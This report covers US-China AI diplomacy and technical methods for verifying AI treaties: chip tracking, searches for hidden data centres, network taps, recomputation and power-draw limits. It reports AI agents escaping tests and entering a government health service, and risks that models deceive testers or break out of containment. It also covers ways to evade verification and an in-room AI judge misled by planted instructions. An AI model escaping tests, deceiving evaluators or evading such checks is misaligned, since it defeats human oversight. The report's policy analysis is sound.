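The talks produced modest results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same points. China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new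 AI safety* (2026).

The main difference is in what each side calls AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when paraphrasing Trump and the ordinary term when paraphrasing Xi. The difference may matter little while the American government uses SI for all AI, but a later administration could read "SI incidents" more narrowly and leave out accidents with less capable systems.

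### How the incident channel might work

If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital network, American investigators would see an intruder coming from Chinese servers but couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. A quick call from Beijing could keep Washington from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche warns of that kind of mistake and argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other.

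The call might never come, because the company would first have to tell its government, and officials would have to decide the incident was serious enough to report. They would also have to admit that a Chinese developer had lost control of a model, and perhaps reveal how capable it was. If they did call, Washington might not believe them, because a government that had ordered the break-in could tell the same story. Trust is low on this subject. At Lima, China said there was no evidence for claims of cyberattacks from China.

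OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has stated publicly whether Washington would have had to notify Beijing if the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry. According to EconoTimes, public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

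Bessent has described a fuller agenda than China has. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither topic. A week after Bessent's remarks, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange. The Korea Times had understood the exchange to be the Shenzhen summit itself, but Xinhua's reports on that summit don't mention a session of the dialogue.

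### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a nuclear statement with Vladimir Putin the same day. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

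VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report doesn't connect these remarks with military decisions, and Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington two months earlier. The evidence for a military commitment is therefore what American officials have said. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails".

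Bessent said both that humans must be involved in "any" military decision and that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". These versions differ if an officer orders an attack and 500 drones then choose their own targets. The first would probably require a person to approve each target, while the officer's order would satisfy the second. The second also fits better with American opposition to binding limits on autonomous weapons.

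*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Requiring human involvement would not prevent this, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved".

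### What each commitment requires

| Commitment | What it promises | Undefined terms | How the other side could notice a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "Control", and whether it extends to warning systems | Spying on the command system, or evidence after a launch | Nothing agreed |
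| Dialogue, September 2026 | The governments exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round by November | Topics, rank of officials, and how often they meet after November | A meeting does not take place | Nothing agreed; the other side could suspend trade or military talks |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The governments set up a way to communicate about AI incidents | "Incident", the deadline for a warning, and whether giving one is compulsory | The victim learns that the other government knew and stayed silent | Nothing agreed; the victim might treat the accident as an attack |
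| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 (American account only) | Humans stay involved in military decisions, and AI does not take "major" actions alone | "Involved", "decision" and "major" | Leaks, captured weapons or intercepted messages, all open to dispute | Nothing agreed; the other side might loosen its own rules |

The dialogue is the easiest commitment to check because it requires so little. To check the two military promises, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence, as the United States did after the 2015 cyber pledge. That pledge at least covered a specific act and was backed by the threat of sanctions. The United States has not announced a penalty for breaking any of the four AI commitments.

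Vagueness may also have made agreement possible. To define "major military actions", the negotiators would have had to decide whether a drone attack on a single ship counted, and each army would have wanted its own plans to remain legal. Officials can still cite a vague promise when they argue against a risky system at home, but it can't reassure a rival who suspects that the system already exists.

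### Dangers both governments recognise

Both governments have reason to fear criminals or terrorists with powerful AI models, since neither controls such groups and both have networks to protect. Poe Zhao, who analyses China's technology industry, told The Indian Express that the most practical subjects for cooperation are warnings about incidents, misuse by non-state groups, and AI agents that nobody can control. Bessent has cited the last two as subjects for the talks.

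However, a rule that kept capable models away from non-state groups would restrict China's main developers more than America's. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, while the main American developers mostly keep theirs on their own servers. On CNBC, Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

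Chinese official texts explicitly address loss of control. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to Zhao, the framework lists the risks that models will improve themselves, deceive the people testing them, or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. On 1 September 2026, China's cyberspace regulator also called for vigilance about frontier models that bypass the controls meant to contain them.

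In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

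An essay in the party's journal shows that its officials can now discuss this danger openly. It doesn't commit the government to anything, and warnings about frontier models also suit China's interests while most of those models are American. Trump, by contrast, called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, though with "some bad elements" that need watching. Both presidents want to keep AI under control, but they have not described the same danger.

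### Different rules at home

Framework 3.0 is guidance that developers can ignore without legal penalty. China's binding rules are mainly in the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The measures set requirements for training data and allow regulators to inspect the data and the algorithms. Some services must also undergo a security assessment before launch, and generated content must uphold "core socialist values".

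The United States relies more on self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access while a model is in training. If a model showed specified dangerous abilities, agreed checkpoints would take effect. The proposal is not American law, and Zhao points out that Chinese rules don't give outside evaluators such a role either.

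Both systems are therefore weak before a model is released to the public, which is when several of the worst accidents of 2026 happened. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped during tests. The Chinese measures apply mainly once a company offers a service to the public, although inspectors can then examine how it trained the model. Zhao adds that publishing a model for download may not clearly count as providing a service.

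These differences would limit any exchange of test methods. American and Chinese experts could probably compare tests of whether a model can hack a power station or escape from a closed network, but they could hardly share a test of political content, because an answer that a Chinese regulator considers unsafe may be ordinary criticism in the United States. The governments would not have to settle what people may say before agreeing on a few physical or digital harms. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

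### Chips and distillation

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to slow China's progress. China has complained about this throughout the talks, in Geneva and again in Lima, where Xi criticised the policy as "small yard, high fences", according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear*. The Trump administration has loosened the controls by licensing sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip. But Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them. Lee reports that Beijing had earlier delayed purchases because some officials feared dependence on American technology, even though Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power.

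On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again by restricting remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The summit went ahead anyway, so the chip dispute doesn't prevent talks, but it makes Chinese officials more likely to see an American safety proposal as another way to hold China back.

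The second dispute is over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique.

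They have a point, because developers everywhere use distillation and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. The 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets doesn't clearly cover this, because a customer who collects a model's answers is using a service the company sells, perhaps in breach of its terms, rather than copying secret files from its network.

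The scale of the damage is also uncertain. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies have a strong reason to limit foreign access to their models. Such limits would make it harder for Chinese experts to test the models independently.

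### Neither government will slow down

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He didn't want to open American work to China while the United States was ahead. By this reasoning, even sharing safety methods puts that lead at risk if the methods reveal how the leading models work.

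China has not offered to slow down either. On 14 September a reporter asked its Foreign Ministry about calls to slow frontier development and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesperson replied that spreading threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Zhao reads the reply as an objection to the framing, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down. Amodei had combined a slowdown with blocking chip sales to China, which would have preserved the American lead. Lee says Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it wants to speed up their use while writing rules for them.

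A joint pause would require both governments to give up some of that ambition, and none of the four existing commitments requires this. Bessent made a similar point on CNBC when he said human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires in January.

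## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the AI systems they build, but researchers have worked out in some detail how each could check that the other was complying with such a limit. Most proposals start by locating the specialised chips that AI runs on. Inspectors could then check what those chips compute, but this would do little to verify compliance if a government had other chips that inspectors hadn't found.

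### Why chips and not code

Training a large model takes algorithms, data, electricity and compute. Code, data and finished models take up little physical space and are easy to copy. Electricity is easier to measure, but every factory and household uses it. Baker and colleagues therefore chose to account for compute. Harack and colleagues make the same choice because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms.

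AI chips are also expensive and hard to make. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and an AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest features.

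### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose a system in which companies and governments would declare who owns large groups of chips and what they use them for. A verifier would then have to establish that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips ran no other large job, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these the verifier checks least well, so even perfect inspections of declared data centres achieve little if the search for hidden ones is poor.

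Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods of verification, which they call layers. Any layer, if complete, should be sufficient on its own, so the system can still work if one fails. The table shows what each would contribute to the search for hidden chips.

| Layer | How it would deal with hidden chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip refuses to do prohibited work | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
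| Devices that read data passing between chips | Verifiers also trace each chip from factory to disposal | Millions of chips are already in use |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signs | Sealed server cases also block prohibited work | Someone has to design, make and fit the cases |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden site | A violator can choose a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose a hidden site | Staff may lie well |
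| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal a site | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The data readers and sensors monitor only chips that the verifier already knows about, so the table pairs them with tracing and sealed cases. Either pairing would work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could evade them.

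The layers that rely on people could start soonest. The technical ones can probably be evaded until researchers solve several hard problems. If the solution requires new chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on one leading family of monitoring devices. Harack and colleagues, who are more hopeful about data centres than about weapons, allow five years for the work. Their forecast uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

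### From factory to data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology way to track AI chips. Each government declares its AI data centres and registers the chips in them. Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare the identifiers of a random sample with the register. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or altered a chip, and monitors watch the gates, as monitors did at Soviet and American missile plants. When an owner sells a chip, the register records the new owner and location.

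New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 plants make them. Inspectors at these plants could check that every chip is entered in the register before it leaves. Scher and Thiergart also suggest housing chips in a small number of large data centres, whoever owns them, and keeping them out of sensitive military sites that no government would open to foreigners.

They estimate that states could set up the register and the inspections in less than a year, and the monitored gates in less than two. Tamper-evident seals and packaging might take one to five years. These estimates assume strong political will. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates mandatory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

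Krawec thinks a public database of news reports, company statements, patents and shipping records would be much easier to start, since it needs nobody's permission. It could also catch some false statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with company announcements about them and finds inconsistencies.

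### How many missing chips would matter

Suppose a treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. How many chips a violator would need depends on a few assumptions:

- The violator uses H100s, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
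- Training uses 40% of that capacity.
- The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- Each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network.

For a run of *C* operations, the number of chips is then

$$N = \frac{C}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx \frac{C}{3.1 \times 10^{21}}$$

The last column below assumes a national stock equal to 2 million H100s, roughly what China had at the end of 2025 based on Epoch AI's estimates.

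| Operations | H100s needed | Power | Share of the national stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.5 MW | 0.016% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 5 MW | 0.16% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 48 MW | 1.6% |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 480 MW | 16% |

With a limit of 10²⁷, inspectors could lose track of one chip in seven and still rule out a violation within 90 days. With a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to account for all but about one in 6,000. Countries with more chips have less room for error. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In a country with seven times the stock in the example, 320,000 chips would be only 2.3% of the total. A run lasting 360 days instead of 90 would also need only a quarter as many chips.

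Random checks are likely to detect large diversions. If someone had removed 32,000 of the 2 million chips from their declared sites, a check of 200 chips would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 3,200 had been removed, the chance would fall to 27%, and inspectors would have to check about 1,900 chips to raise it to 95%. However, sampling from the register cannot reveal chips that were never registered.

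Calculations like these don't settle how many checks a treaty needs. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks, an American website on security policy, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

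### Searching for hidden sites

Data centres give off a lot of heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, and sometimes the fans on each unit, to estimate a site's power use.

Satellite images can reveal large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Satellites would therefore probably reveal the 10²⁶ run in the table above, but not the 10²⁵ run,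 if nobody tried to hide them.

Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a government hiding a site might control the power company that keeps the records. The site might not even need the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more.

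Deliberate concealment makes undeclared data centres much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The seabed is one suggested hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that supplying power and cooling there would be manageable. Repairs would not be manageable, because faults are frequent and many need a technician on site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the system had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. An underground site or a disguised factory would be more practical.

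A state could also divide the work among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, connected by long-distance links. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Even if dividing the work raised the cost by 30%, a government could afford it. They conclude that verifiers should mainly track chips and search for secret buildings as a backup.

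People may be the best source of leads on undeclared data centres, because developing a large AI model involves so many of them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these figures probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests interviewing cooling technicians and hardware sellers as well as researchers. Regular meetings with foreign verifiers could make it harder for a government to silence staff.

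A secret training run might still go undetected. It might need a few hundred people for a few months, and fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering. The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger, yet it took a defector to expose it.

### Chips already sold, smuggled or made in China

Tracing chips from the factory does not cover those that left it years ago. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. They expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more work. If each were as powerful as an H100, that would be enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ operations.

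Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's computing power. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China could easily declare. But declaring them would expose companies that had broken American export rules, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty.

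Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply over fibre that returns within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip appear farther away, but not nearer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this check would take two to four years to introduce. A state that extracted the key could have another machine reply in the chip's place, and according to the draft treaty's commentary, today's chips probably could not resist such an attack.

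A chip that someone has unplugged from the internet sends no answer, so the verifier knows that it is missing but not where it is. A stricter design would make chips stop working unless the verifier regularly renewed a licence. Hidden chips would then stop working when their licences expired, but whoever controlled the licences could also shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. China is already wary of such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

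Inspectors at TSMC would never see the chips that China makes itself, so a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese plants too. Huawei makes its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC. It accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret plant for frontier chips. A country would be more likely to cheat by making more chips at a known plant than it reports. Export controls keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, but they also give China a reason to build a separate supply chain, which makes chips harder to count.

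### When fewer chips will do

The case for counting chips depends on dangerous AI needing many of them. But developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 320,000 H100s to train today would take about 36,000 in two years and 4,000 in four, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. If verification takes five years to build, as Harack and colleagues suggest, it will have to detect training runs that use 1/243 of the compute of those that first worried governments.

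In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI gave a larger figure, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But this measures cost, not compute. Its main example is the price per question of running a finished model on a science test, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Anyone who mistakenly applied the 13-fold rate to training would expect the 320,000 chips to fall to 1,900 in two years, instead of 36,000. Price estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and performance level.

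Counting chips is even less useful for controlling models that are already public. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. An agreement might delay the training of a dangerous model, but it could not stop people from running the model at home once it was released.

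Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed threshold can work indefinitely. They want policymakers to revise it over time and use verification to watch the most advanced projects, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. The threshold could then rise as the largest projects grow, which makes sense if the main danger comes from the leading projects.

If the danger is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall instead. At a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁵ in a little over four years. Each cut would make the limit apply to more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Governments would also have to agree on each cut, which would be hard under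 a consensus rule. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the limit automatically each year unless the parties voted to stop.

States could also try to slow the decline by limiting research into more efficient algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including some for finding secret projects. But a new algorithm can start with a few people and a small experiment, so verifiers would again have to look for ideas and code, which are much harder to find than chips.

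## Checking what declared AI chips compute

A verifier who has located a country's AI chips must still find out what they are computing. The same 100,000 chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that a treaty forbids. Inspectors could find out by reading the data on the machines, but those data include the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Researchers are therefore trying to build a digital equivalent of New START's warhead covers, which let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design.

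### Two sides that trust none of each other's machines

Researchers describe the problem as a game between a prover, who operates the data centre and makes claims about it, and a verifier, who wants evidence for those claims. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes the hardest version, in which each player is a government working with all of its country's companies. The prover may want to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier may want to steal model weights, code and customers' data.

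Neither side can safely rely on a chip the other supplied. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore wants each side to bring its own computers and compare the results. The only parts both must trust contain no computing logic, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres that sends the same light to both sides. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope.

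The verifier only has to make cheating too risky, not impossible, because an operator whose government wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time.

### Recording first and checking later

In this design, the verifier doesn't see the data centre's traffic but receives enough information to stop the operator from changing the record later. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract.

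1. A network tap, a device on the cable between the chips and the outside world, copies the data passing in both directions. It computes a hash of each group of data packets without knowing which ones belong to the contract.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets left with them.
3. The operator stores the original data and writes a manifest, which declares what each stretch of hashes contains. One entry might say that certain hashes are the answer to a particular request.
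4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three small groups of computers in that room rerun the declared workload. The operator trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. The computers compare their results with the recorded output and with one another. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

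Any later change to the data would alter the hashes, so the operator commits to the record before learning which parts the verifier will check.

Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which are too complicated for the verifier to trust fully. Cankaya solves this by having a small trusted computer give the fast chips the inputs but not the recorded answer. A sabotaged chip can't copy an answer it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation.

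*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the device for the network boundary. Besides computing hashes, the device removes places where the operator could hide a message. For example, it replaces the arbitrary numbers in network packets with random ones, which it generates by combining a secret number from each side. Each side commits to its number before either reveals its own, so neither can control the result.

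A failed check doesn't always prove cheating. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the check. But if the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the cause could be a false declaration, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. Accepting every technical excuse would let cheaters escape detection, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. Cankaya leaves the rules for investigating such cases to negotiators, which is reasonable for an engineering paper but omits a large part of the problem.

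Recomputation also shows only that a calculation happened as declared, not that the rules allowed it. If a treaty permits only models on an approved list, computers can check for an exact match, as chemical inspectors' instruments do with listed substances. But checking compliance with a ban on using AI for fraud requires judging what the text means. Cankaya suggests that another AI model could read the text inside the sealed room and release only a verdict. That model would make mistakes, and the text might contain instructions designed to mislead it.

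### How many samples are enough

If a fraction *p* of the recorded workloads break the rules, and a check always recognises a violation, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Checks | One in 100 breaks the rules | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

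The size of the data centre doesn't appear in the formula. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. With 3,000 checks, the verifier would examine about one request in 5.7 million and still have a 95% chance of catching an operator who broke the rules in one request in 1,000.

But one in 1,000 would be 17 million requests a day. If a government instead used the chips for 10,000 forbidden requests a day, perhaps to plan cyberattacks, the same 3,000 checks would have a 0.18% chance of finding one on any given day and about a 47% chance over a year. Random sampling therefore suits rules against large activities, such as training a new model, much better than rules against rare but dangerous uses.

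### Why rounding makes the comparison harder

Two chips can run the same model on the same question and get slightly different numbers. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip and its software.

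If a verifier ignored small differences, the operator could use them to carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could pass unnoticed with each token, a word or part of a word that the model produces. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that all the chips are fully busy and that the operator controls every answer. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

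*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that differences between runs of the same AI computation are mostly not random. When the chip model, software and settings stayed the same, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different cards from different cloud providers. The only exceptions came from certain code for compressed models, because that code adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

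Most of the information a verifier needs stays fixed while a model runs. Only the batch size, the number of requests the chip handles together, changes, so the operator has to log one extra number at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the calculations of four Nvidia chip models bit for bit. A verifier can then check the rounding errors, which would usually differ if the operator had used different software or added undeclared requests to a batch. The tests covered models answering questions, not training, and the program is not yet optimized for speed.

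*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar way to limit hidden messages. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output. Any part the computation can't predict might contain smuggled information, so better predictions reduce the amount that could be smuggled.

### What a tap at the boundary misses

Taps at the boundary can show that results are leaving the data centre, but not what is being calculated inside it. This limitation matters more for a calculation with a short answer than for a hidden training run, which produces a large file that somebody eventually has to move or use.

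Data could also leave by other routes, such as radio waves or power lines, so the verifier would need guards, sensors, electrical filters and perhaps jammers. Cankaya thinks the verifier could realistically keep these leaks below a kilobit a second, but not stop them entirely. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to get out, but a password would take less than a second.

Declared training is harder to check than declared question-answering. A few hundred chips can answer questions as a self-contained group, which a verifier can check by tapping the cables that leave the group. Training may connect every chip in the building, so the verifier has to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the internal cables, which carry far more data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the outer boundary would have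 an upfront cost below 0.01% of the data centre's cost, but expects that internal taps would have to be introduced gradually.

### What electricity use can show

Power meters could give the verifier separate evidence of how much the chips are computing. Every computation uses electricity, and the operator can't alter readings from a meter that the verifier controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much hidden computation such readings could rule out on Nvidia's A100 chip.

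Their answer is an upper bound on hidden work, expressed as a share of the most work the chip could do in the same time using the declared type of arithmetic. A bound of one would mean that the reading can't exclude hidden work equal to the chip's full capacity. With only a power reading and the declared type of arithmetic, the bound is 1.16 in the worst case.

The bound is so high because the energy used per operation varies. Across all the types of arithmetic tested, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. The same reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

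Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, leaving 58%. The A100 can do a simpler type of arithmetic at twice the speed, so the free time is worth 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues don't show that anyone could hide this much. In their tests they hid 0.41 without producing a suspicious reading, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

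The bound falls if the verifier can add information or justify further assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| Condition added | Bound |
|---|---|
| The verifier has the power reading and has checked the declared type of arithmetic | 1.16 |
| The verifier recomputes the declared work to measure its energy cost, and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the parts of an AI model that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
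| The chip was already in use, so it can't have been drawing as little power as a cold one | 0.059 |

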